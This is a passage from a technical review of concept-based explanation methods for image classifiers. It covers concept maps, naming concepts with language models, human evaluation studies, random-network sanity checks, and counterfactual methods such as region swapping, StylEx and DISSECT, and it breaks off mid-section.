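De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, do something similar for concepts defined by example pictures. They compute a CAV as a difference of averages and average it over positions, which leaves one number p(k) for each channel k. The concept map is

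M = max(0, Σ p(k) × A(k))

where A(k) is the channel's activation at each position. They then rescale the map against a fixed range. Typical high values in the concept's own example pictures set the top, and the same calculation on the negative pictures sets the bottom. A faint concept therefore stays faint, which ICE's scaling does not guarantee.

To measure the concept's contribution to a class, they compute integrated gradients for every activation and keep the positive ones. They weight these by how closely each channel is tied to the concept, multiply by the map, and sum the results. In one of their examples, a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The contributions of different concepts need not add up to the logit. "Spotted" and "black and white" could each account for more than half, because both can include the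 same activations.

They tested the method on networks trained with coloured letter tags on some or all of the pictures. The attributions mostly matched what the networks relied on. When every training picture had a tag, the network did not use the zebra tag and classified any picture without one of the other two tags as a zebra. The method correctly gave the zebra tag almost no credit, but because it discards negative contributions, it could not show directly that the other tags counted against "zebra".

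### One image from score to region

In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues examined a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 had classified as a traffic light. They first ran a discovery method on 500 pictures of traffic lights. The method crops the regions where groups of channels are active, factorises the activations of the crops with NMF, and represents each concept by its 50 strongest crops. They then used Visual-TCAV to score these concepts for the volcano photograph.

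The crops for the concept that contributed most to the "traffic light" score showed traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map highlighted the electricity cables in the photograph. The crops for the second concept showed cars on a road, and its map highlighted the bottom of the photograph. The researchers suggest that the training set had too few images of volcanoes near cities, and that the network learned to associate roads and cables with traffic lights.

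This is more informative than the heatmap alone, and it could be tested by painting out the cables and classifying the picture again. The researchers did not report doing so for this photograph. The direction Visual-TCAV scored was a new CAV computed from the 50 crops and a set of random pictures, so it may differ from the direction NMF found.

### When the active patch is not the evidence

These maps mostly assume that a concept activates where the evidence for it appears in the image. In a transformer, patches exchange information from the first layers on, so a patch of sky can carry information about an object on the other side of the image. Kim and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder concept in CLIP that was most active on an irrelevant background patch. When they traced the activation back to the pixels, they found that it came from a heap of spilled pills, and they named the concept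 "Despair".

Another concept seemed to be active in arbitrary places. Tracing it led to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers named it "Three", which nobody would have guessed from the active patches.

To check the tracing, the researchers added patches back to a blank canvas in order of importance and measured how quickly the concept's activation returned. Adding patches in the traced order generally restored the activation faster than adding the most active patches first. The test supports the choice of regions, but the names are still the researchers' interpretation of a few pictures, and "Despair" in particular goes well beyond pills.

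### Choosing the words

Most names come from a person looking at examples. Zhang's team asked participants to describe each concept in one or two words of their own. They avoided offering a list because someone who is unsure can still pick the closest option, which makes a concept seem clearer than it is.

Automatic methods that choose names from a list also can't name a concept that isn't on it. The earliest, Network Dissection, compares the regions where a neuron (a single channel, or a direction with only one non-zero entry) is active with the objects, parts and textures that people have outlined in pictures. It scores each label by dividing the area shared by the active and outlined regions by the total area they cover. If the neuron is active on 100 pixels, "wheel" covers 80, and they share 60, the score is 60 / 120, or 0.5. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, so it can't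 be labelled "ski pants" if nobody has outlined ski pants in the pictures.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match dictionary entries to labels for whole pictures, such as "striped belly" for a bird. Because an autoencoder can split one property among several entries, they let a group of entries share a label and count the group as active if any member is. They add entries to the group one at a time as long as the match improves.

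Their own example shows a limit of this rule. If one entry responds to stripes and another to bellies, a group that is active when either one is would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. The rule is better suited to cases where, for example, one entry responds to striped bellies on small birds and another to striped bellies on large birds.

A good match can also arise by chance or because two properties often occur together. A larger dictionary has more entries that might happen to fit, so Klotz's team subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also made pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a plain belly and a striped one, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off as the label implied. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their entries tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so choosing a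 dictionary by label matches alone would probably lead to one that is too large. The researchers recommend moderate sizes.

### Naming with language models

CLIP-Dissect replaces labelled pictures with a list of words. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture in a collection. The method then chooses the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on the pictures that activate it most.

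Newer methods let a language model propose the words. LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds:

1. A language model reads the names tried so far, with their scores, and suggests a new one.
2. A text-to-image model draws five pictures of it.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the name's score.

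In the last step, the language model suggests a broader name that covers the best three. For one neuron, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting", which scored higher than the broader suggestion, "table-based exercise". On average, the language model supplied the winning name for 25% of neurons, and the rest kept a name from the original list.

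Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a language model both to name concepts and to test the names. They divide pictures into patches and have a model caption each one. A language model reads the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a concept, along with each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and infers what the concept is. To test the description, a language model uses it to predict activations from the captions of ten other pictures, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

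This test is stricter than asking whether a name fits the top pictures, because the description has to predict something. The description can succeed only if the captions mention the right property. If a concept responds to a fine weave but the captions read "jacket", the description will probably be "jacket" too. Chiaburu's team found that the usual measures of an autoencoder's interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

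### How well the names predict activations

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement so far of how well names fit neurons. The researchers asked people which pictures contained the named thing, and estimated the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations over all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They tested 100 neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In earlier studies, people judged whether a name fitted the pictures that activated a neuron most.

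| Method | How it finds a name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to activations across their whole range | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches a list of words using CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model runs its own experiments on the neuron | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high and low activations | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarises captions of the top crops | 0.12 |

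At a correlation of 0.19, the name accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The correlation is low partly because the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 pictures, one such rater would report it in about 6,500 where it is absent. The researchers corrected for this statistically and concentrated on the pictures most likely to matter, but the correction can't be perfect. When they replaced the raters with SigLIP, the correlations for Linear Explanations rose to 0.24 and 0.30.

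A neuron may also need more than one name. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the transformer, allowing an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron raised the SigLIP-based correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. Directions from a sparse autoencoder are meant to be less mixed than single neurons. Oikarinen's team expect language-model methods to do better on these directions but did not test this.

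Zaigrajew's team show how much the choice of measure matters. Pictures they made from LINE's names activated the neuron more than control pictures did in 95% of comparisons. On the same neurons, the correlation between activations and SigLIP's score for how well the name fits each picture averaged only 0.047, which was still the best of the four methods tested. The exact value means little, since CLIP-Dissect scored 0.033 here on a ResNet-50 layer where Oikarinen's team had measured 0.19 with their own SigLIP test. But the gap between the two measures makes sense, because LINE searches for whatever activates a neuron most, and a name can describe that well without accounting for thousands of weaker responses.

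### How names mislead

Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 10 for zebras, 4 for tigers and 3 for deckchairs. The top 20 crops will all be zebras, so anyone would name the concept "zebra", although it is closer to "stripes". The difference matters when a deckchair is misclassified. Oikarinen's team attribute the weak results of the language-model methods, whose names were often too specific, to this focus on the top pictures. Linear Explanations was the only method they tested that fits the whole range, and it did best. A simple precaution is to look at crops from the middle of the range before choosing a name.

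A name can also fit the pictures without describing what the network computes. If every crop shows a hand holding a fish, the concept could be the hand, the fish or the greenish background. Zaigrajew's team tried to distinguish between such possibilities by having an image model remove only the named object. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of the neurons named after them almost to zero. In other cases, the image model failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so any remaining activation could mean either that the name was wrong or that the edit was bad. Even a name that passes this test describes only what activates the concept, not how the concept affects the class.

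Some directions may have no word that describes them. Fel and colleagues admit that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label, and that choosing a label anyway invites confirmation bias. Bianchi's team discard concepts whose crops the network represents too differently from one another, including one for "volcano" that they could not interpret. Discarding them makes the explanation tidier, but the network may still rely on the discarded concepts.

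Automatic methods rarely leave a concept unnamed. LINE always returns its highest-scoring name, even when its search never came close to the right one. It missed a feature related to graduation clothes because none of its starting names led the search to that idea. Its researchers expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images, which general language and image models may handle poorly. A name is easier to trust if the method reports a score with it and can answer "unknown" when the score is low.

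## Tests with people and with known ground truth

The person who names a concept usually sees only a handful of crops. To check whether the concept is any use to others, researchers run studies that address quite different questions:

- Can people see what a concept's examples have in common?
- Does the explanation help people predict what the classifier will do?
- Does the method find the properties that the classifier really uses?

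A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues noted in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) that earlier studies of concept methods had only asked people to match images with concepts, which does not measure what people learn about the model.

### Seeing what the examples share

For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 people six images at a time and asked which one did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing. ACE's concepts were evidently coherent, but the scores were so close to 100% that the test could hardly rank good methods. ACE also selects its examples for similarity, because it keeps only the segments closest to each cluster's centre.

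In a second study, 30 people saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They were asked to choose the more meaningful set, and 95.6% of their choices were correct. They then described the chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". An explanation based on faces differs from one based on whole people, even though all of them could see that the segments belonged together.

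CRAFT's version of the odd-one-out test used five crops from the same class, one of them from a different concept. Fel and colleagues gave it to 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. The experts found the odd crop 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With sub-concepts, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, although only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant.

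The same people also saw single crops and chose whether each better fitted the sub-concept or its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This supports CRAFT's recursion less than it seems to, because a narrower group usually resembles its members more closely. A brown dog fits "brown dogs" better than "dogs", even if the network doesn't distinguish the colours.

Zhang and colleagues gave 157 participants a harder task in their study of ICE. In each question, participants saw an image with one region highlighted and had to match that region to one of five concepts from the same class. The table gives the share of correct matches.

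| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA significantly in all three cases, which supports the argument that directions are harder to read when they can cancel each other out. NMF beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3. Participants also wrote a short description of each concept, and the descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF than for PCA, but only on the birds. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were right about half as often as people who saw NMF concepts, but were just as confident (78% in both groups).

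Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar task to test HU-MCD, the method that starts from segmentation masks. Each of the 41 participants saw concepts from three methods and could select up to three candidates or none.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable | Recognisable and described uniquely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
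| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

The last column excludes concepts if the participant used the same description for another candidate in the same question. MCD's score falls the most under this count because, the researchers explain, its concepts for a class are often recognisable but hard to tell apart.

HU-MCD's advantage probably comes partly from how it displays concepts. It shows outlined objects and parts, while MCD shows blocks from a coarse grid. An outlined tyre is easier to recognise than a blocky one, even if both concepts describe the network equally well. Scores also depend on the task. ACE scored 99% when people had to spot a stray image and 43% when they had to place a new region among five related concepts, so percentages from different studies are not comparable.

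### How a study's design can inflate its scores

These studies use images that activate a concept unusually strongly. Zhang's team drew each test image from the 10% that activated the concept most, so that people would not be asked, for example, to find a tail in a picture without one. This is reasonable, but it leaves weaker responses untested.

Both matching studies also excluded participants who scored below 20%, the expected result of guessing. This removes some careless answers, but it also inflates the average score because it removes only the unlucky guessers. If everyone guessed on 15 five-option questions, the remaining participants would average about 27%.

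Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more serious problem with a common test of single neurons. Participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have lowered accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

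Participants could apparently rule out the wrong answer from the weakly activating images. In an earlier study, the ResNet had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. These scores are 23 and about 26 points above the new baselines, so comparing the models by their gain over baseline reverses their order. The odd-one-out test may have a similar weakness, because someone can reject a strange image without knowing what the others have in common.

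The researchers replaced the choice between images with two open tasks. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder concept, heatmaps showing where it was active, and one synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new image or described the concept in their own words.

The score for a click compares its position with a heatmap of the concept. If p is the percentile of the heatmap value at the click and m is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

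s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If the average value is at the 70th percentile and the click lands at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75. A click on a spot with the average value always scores 0.5, no matter how concentrated or spread out the concept is.

The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Concepts from a transformer trained on labelled images had a median click score of 86%, compared with 79.7% for CLIP and 71% for DINOv2, which are the same size. Descriptions of its concepts were also more consistent. Concepts active in a small area tended to be easier to understand. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its concepts were.

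Confidence was again misleading, as people were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, which came last for clicks and for agreement between descriptions. Relying on ratings alone is therefore risky, as in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), where 16 participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether concepts were interpretable.

Multiple-choice naming, which Zhang's team had avoided, is still in use. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) describes a study of 32 people that included choosing between the new method's label, CLIP-Dissect's label, a random label and "none of the above". Participants preferred the new method's labels to CLIP-Dissect's.

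Free descriptions and predictions give more information but take longer. Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to name concepts and then predict their activations. They limited the study to two concepts, one for bare branches and one for water, because even these took an average of 25 minutes.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that measures whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants study five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation of each answer. They then predict its answers for seven new images. They do this in three sessions, each with new examples.

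The test images come without explanations, because an explanation that gave away the answer would get a perfect score even if participants learned nothing about how the classifier works. Participants can look back at the training examples, so the test depends less on memory.

The utility score compares people who trained with explanations and people who trained without them:

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

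For example, people who studied CRAFT explanations of a classifier for wolves and huskies were right 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. People without explanations averaged 61.6%, so CRAFT's utility is 94.5 / 61.6, or 1.53. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

The benchmark has three scenarios. The wolf and husky classifier relies on backgrounds such as snow and grass instead of the animal. The leaf classifier separates two plant families that people cannot easily distinguish by leaf shape. The fox scenario uses an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the wolves and the foxes, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so people who named the animal correctly would score 50% for predicting its answers.

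Fel and colleagues added the concept methods to the original heatmap results:

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

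In the wolf test, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts could predict the classifier's decisions almost without error. Adding heatmaps of each concept raised utility from 1.38 to 1.53, close to the 1.62 that perfect accuracy would give. This suggests that it helps to see where a concept occurs as well as what it looks like.

CRAFT's lead on the leaves is too small to mean much. Its participants averaged 86.1% and SmoothGrad's averaged 85.0%, with only about 30 people in each group. Fel's team also recruited new people for the concept methods and compared them with participants from an earlier study. Both studies used the same platform and screening, but people were not randomly assigned to CRAFT or SmoothGrad.

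On the foxes, no group that saw explanations beat the group that saw none, which averaged 60%. People who saw CRAFT's concepts averaged 52% and those who saw ACE's averaged 47%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why clear concepts may not help

Colin and colleagues had suggested why heatmaps fail on the foxes. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that utility fell as similarity rose. They concluded that people may also need to know what the classifier detects in those regions.

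CRAFT was designed to supply this information, but it did not help. The explanation could still be right, because CRAFT may have shown the wrong details. "Ears" and "fur" can be coherent and important concepts for both kinds of fox, but to predict a mistake, people need to know how the pictures the classifier gets right differ from those it gets wrong. A list of the most important concepts for each class may not include that difference.

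The extra material may also distract people. The unrelated heatmaps slightly lowered accuracy for both wolves and foxes, which the researchers took as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. With only 15 training examples, someone who spends the time studying fur patterns may overlook a simpler regularity in the classifier's answers.

Even a correct list of concepts may add little. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, named concepts had only a small advantage over example pictures, even though the study favoured the concepts by using only images for which the weighted concepts pointed to the same class as the model. In ordinary use, some explanations would point to a different class.

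Measures that don't involve people are not a safe substitute for tests that do. Colin's team compared how useful heatmaps were to people with how they scored on a pixel-deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and may have been slightly less useful. Deleting concepts instead of pixels is a similar test, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help anyone.

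Language models could make prediction studies cheaper by taking the participant's place. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a description of the task and the important concepts, sees examples of the classifier's answers, and predicts the classifier's answers to new examples. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation and work out the answer from the input alone. Its accuracy is then no evidence that the concepts were useful. Comparing the same model's accuracy with and without explanations, as in the utility score, would help to reveal this.

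### Recovering cues that researchers planted

To check whether a method finds what a classifier uses, researchers need a classifier whose cues they already know. The caption experiment tested TCAV this way on concepts that people supply. To test methods that discover concepts themselves, Yeh and colleagues made images containing up to 15 coloured shapes, each included with probability one half. Only five shapes affected the correct labels, and their colours were random, so an accurate network had to recognise those five by shape.

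Each method had to return five concepts. Twenty people took part, and eight of them tested each method. For each concept, they looked at the ten closest examples and chose the shape that most of the examples shared. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes people identified, and the number of concepts for which people tended to agree on an answer.

| Method | Relevant shapes found | Concepts agreed on |
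|---|---|---|
| Yeh's method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, with its usual segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

People agreed about most of ACE's concepts, but those concepts revealed only about three of the five relevant shapes. The concepts would probably have scored well in an odd-one-out study. Yeh's method found all five shapes, but the conditions suited it because it searches for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy, the shapes occurred independently, and the researchers knew how many concepts to request.

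Sixt and colleagues made the task more realistic by planting cues that occupy the same part of the image. They drew two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks and gave each kind a different leg position. They also made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks partly predictive of its kind, but kept the background and posture unrelated to it.

A network may not use a planted cue, so the researchers changed each attribute separately and recorded how often the prediction flipped. Each participant then saw one type of explanation and judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network's predictions. One group saw discovered concepts, and another saw a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output.

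| Attribute | Meant to be relevant | Predictions flipped | Correct with concepts | Correct with image grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 41.7% | 46% | 86% |
| Colour | yes | 7.1% | 32% | 59% |
| Block shape | yes | 3.9% | 32% | 93% |
| Background | no | 2.6% | 19% | 96% |
| Posture | no | 3.6% (bending) | 32% | 70% |

The concept group averaged 32.2%, below the 50% that random answers would give, while the grid group averaged 80.8%. The concepts misled people. For example, 81% of the concept group thought the background was relevant. A third group, which saw counterfactual images, averaged 84.5%, not significantly better than the grid group's score.

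Participants' comments help explain the failure. One expected the explanation to highlight only the legs and spine if leg position mattered, but it always highlighted at least the whole animal. The same pixels show the animal's colour, block shape and posture, so highlighting them could mean that any of these mattered.

The study used a weak version of a concept method. The network's activations included negative numbers, so the researchers dropped ICE's rule against them. This brings the method closer to PCA, which did worst in Zhang's study. Even the five concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). A better dictionary might have narrowed the gap, but when a region covers the whole animal, people would still have to guess which of its properties mattered.

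The "correct" answers are also less clear-cut than the scores suggest. Bending the animal flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the block shape, but block shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while bending pushed it either way. People who marked posture as relevant had some justification, although the study counted their answer as wrong.

Sparse autoencoders can also reconstruct activations well but fail to find planted features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

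### Networks with random weights

When researchers have no planted cues, they can at least check whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. They replace the trained weights with random numbers and run the concept method again. If the concepts stay the same, they must come from the images or the method.

Fel and colleagues ran this check on CRAFT with a ResNet-50 and the class "chain saw". The random network's top concepts grouped crops mainly by colour and differed greatly from the trained network's, so the researchers concluded that CRAFT passes. The result rules out an explanation that ignores the weights, a fault that other researchers had found in some heatmaps. It does not establish that the trained network's concepts are behind its decisions, because a method could respond to the weights and still miss an important cue.

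The random network's concepts can also be coherent. People would easily pick out one red crop among five green ones, and most would call the concept "green". Concepts from a network that has learned nothing can therefore score high on the odd-one-out test.

Automatic scores have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and found that concepts from random networks could score surprisingly close to those from trained ones. One proposed reason is that the input already contains sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. For images, that structure could include patches of similar colour or texture.

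Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, by fixing either its directions or its pattern of activity at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known properties from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

The CRAFT check would be more informative if people also took the odd-one-out test on the random network's concepts. If they scored 70% with the trained network and 65% with the random one, most of the coherence would not come from training. A large gap would be better evidence that people were recognising something the network had learned.

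## Finding concepts through counterfactual images

Concept discovery looks for properties that recur across the pictures of a class, while a counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to one picture that would change its label. For a photograph of a cat, discovery might return "pointed ears" and a score for that concept. A counterfactual would be an edited version of the photograph, perhaps with drooping ears, that the network labels "dog". In their survey, Wan and colleagues group counterfactual methods separately from methods that record associations.

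| | Concept discovery | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What do pictures of this class share inside the network? | What small change would alter this prediction? |
| Unit | A direction in the activations, shown through crops | An original picture and an edited one |
| Scope | Usually a whole class | One prediction |
| Requirements | Many pictures and access to a layer | A target class and a source of realistic changes |
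| Typical failure | The property recurs but does not affect the output | The output changes but people cannot interpret the edit |

Researchers can also combine counterfactual images with concept attribution by looking for changes that recur across images. For example, if drooping ears appear in the counterfactuals of many different cats, they are a candidate concept for the whole class.

### Searching for a small change

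Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < 0 and x′ ∈ M

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the edited one, and d measures the distance between them. The score s is positive when the classifier chooses the original class and negative when it chooses the target. M is the set of realistic images. Many methods use a softer version that adds the two goals together:

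minimise L(x′) + λ d(x, x′)

L is large while the classifier still prefers the original class. The search reaches the target class easily when λ is small, but it may change the whole picture. Increasing λ limits these changes, and at large values the picture stays almost the same and may keep its original label.

If the search isn't restricted to realistic images, it usually finds a change that nobody can see. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and a small change to any of them changes s by 0.01 times as much. Shifting every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256, in whichever direction lowers s would then lower it by about 6. That could easily change the label, but the two pictures would look identical. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. It reveals a weakness in the classifier but does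 not identify a property that people could name.

Realism alone does not solve the problem. Bender's team point out that a classifier's output can also fluctuate erratically among realistic images, and the smallest change may exploit one of these fluctuations. They also question whether the smallest change is the best one to show. If a face is near the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to unrelated pixels may change the label. A clear change to the mouth would be larger but much easier to understand.

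### Swapping regions between two pictures

One way to avoid unnatural pixels is to borrow the change from a real picture. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take a picture I of one class and a second picture I′ that the classifier assigns to the target class. They run both through the encoder part h, then copy cells of the activation grid from the second picture into the first:

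h(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ h(I) + a ∘ P h(I′)

The list a has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep. P rearranges the second picture's cells, so any cell can go in any position, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list. The aim is to change the label with as few replacements as possible.

Trying every combination of swaps would take too long, so the method makes one swap at a time. In VGG-16, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps. The method tries all of these, keeps the one that most increases the target's probability, and repeats until the label changes.

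On photographs of 200 bird species, this took an average of 7.4 swaps when the researchers chose the target species at random and 5.3 when it resembled the original. The best cell to replace stayed the same 78% of the time when they used a different picture of the same target species, and 42% of the time when they changed the species. The explanation therefore depended more on the target species than on the picture used to represent it.

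Some swaps were easy to interpret. When the network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, the method copied in a red wing spot that was hard to see in the original image. But another swap replaced a bird's head with the other bird's legs. The objective does not favour matching parts. If the network's classification head only averaged the cells and took a weighted sum, as in ResNet-50, the best swap would remove the cell with the weakest evidence for the target class over the original class and insert the one with the strongest, whatever the cells showed.

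*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a term that rewards swaps between similar parts. A separate network, trained without labels, estimates how well two cells match. The method can also take cells from several pictures of the target species. With both changes, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The extra pictures caused the fall, because the matching term alone raised the number to 6.8. The matching term also makes the explanation slightly less faithful, because it is less likely to show when the classifier would accept legs in place of a head.

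Goyal's team tested whether their explanations could teach people to tell bird species apart. Each participant practised on nine pictures of two species and then classified five new ones from memory. After a wrong answer during practice, one group saw the regions the method would swap, another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, averaged 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% with neither. The evidence is weak, since the researchers reported confidence levels of only 87% for the advantage over no explanation and 51% for the advantage over heatmaps.

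Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger version with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. Participants studied pictures with everything blurred except the chosen regions. They later identified 80.5% of the test birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for those who had seen regions from Goyal's method. Both experiments measured how well people learned to recognise birds, which they could do without learning how the classifier makes its mistakes.

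### StylEx: one property at a time

Region swapping can only use what the second picture contains. An image generator can instead change one property gradually and leave the rest of the picture alone. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) called StyleGAN2. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In StyleGAN2, a list of style coordinates controls the image, and a single coordinate often controls one recognisable property, such as the size of an animal's pupils.

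An ordinary GAN may leave out details that matter to the classifier, so StylEx includes the classifier in the training. An encoder turns each real picture into coordinates, and the generator rebuilds the picture from these coordinates and the classifier's output for the real picture. Training penalises any difference between that output and the classifier's output for the rebuilt picture.

A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that matter across many pictures. To explain "cat" in a classifier of cats and dogs, it goes through these steps:

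1. It takes a set of dog pictures and moves each coordinate up and down in every one, recording the change in the cat logit.
2. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
3. It sets aside the pictures in which this change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

Suppose that moving one coordinate raises the cat logit by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 in three pictures, an average of 1.1. If a large effect means more than 0.8, the method removes the first two pictures and chooses the next coordinate by its effect on the third. The final list therefore tends to cover different ways of raising the cat logit instead of repeating the strongest one.

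The researchers applied StylEx to seven classifiers. For six of these, they used 1,000 pictures per classifier to measure how often changing up to ten coordinates altered the label.

| Classifier | Ordinary GAN | GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cats | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
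| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinal images, where the ordinary GAN produced only healthy-looking ones. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that altering ten coordinates rarely changed the label, but altering 40 changed it in 94% of pictures.

In a user study, people watched two animations of one coordinate and then chose which of two new animations showed the same one. They were right 92 to 98% of the time on the four classifiers tested, against 50% for guessing. When other participants described the changes in a few words, their descriptions shared a word for every coordinate but one. The study did not include retinal images. This gap matters because a generator trained with a classifier could learn to add faint patterns that sway the classifier but that people overlook. The main retinal coordinates did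 match known signs of disease, which makes such patterns a less likely explanation.

### DISSECT: several routes to the same class

StylEx trains the generator first and searches for concepts afterwards. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, build the search into the training. Their generator G receives a picture x, a concept number k and a desired probability α, and learns to satisfy

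f(G(x, α, k)) ≈ α

where f is the classifier's probability for the target class. For a melanoma classifier, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 might produce three versions of a skin lesion with increasingly jagged borders. The researchers call such a series a concept traversal.

Nothing so far prevents every concept number from producing the same change. To prevent this, another network takes the original and edited pictures and predicts which concept number the generator used. The penalty is −log p(k), where p(k) is the probability the network gives to the correct number. The penalty is close to zero when the concepts are easy to tell apart, but rises to −log 0.5, or about 0.69, when two concepts look identical and the network gives each a probability of 0.5.

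The researchers tried DISSECT on three classifiers with known cues:

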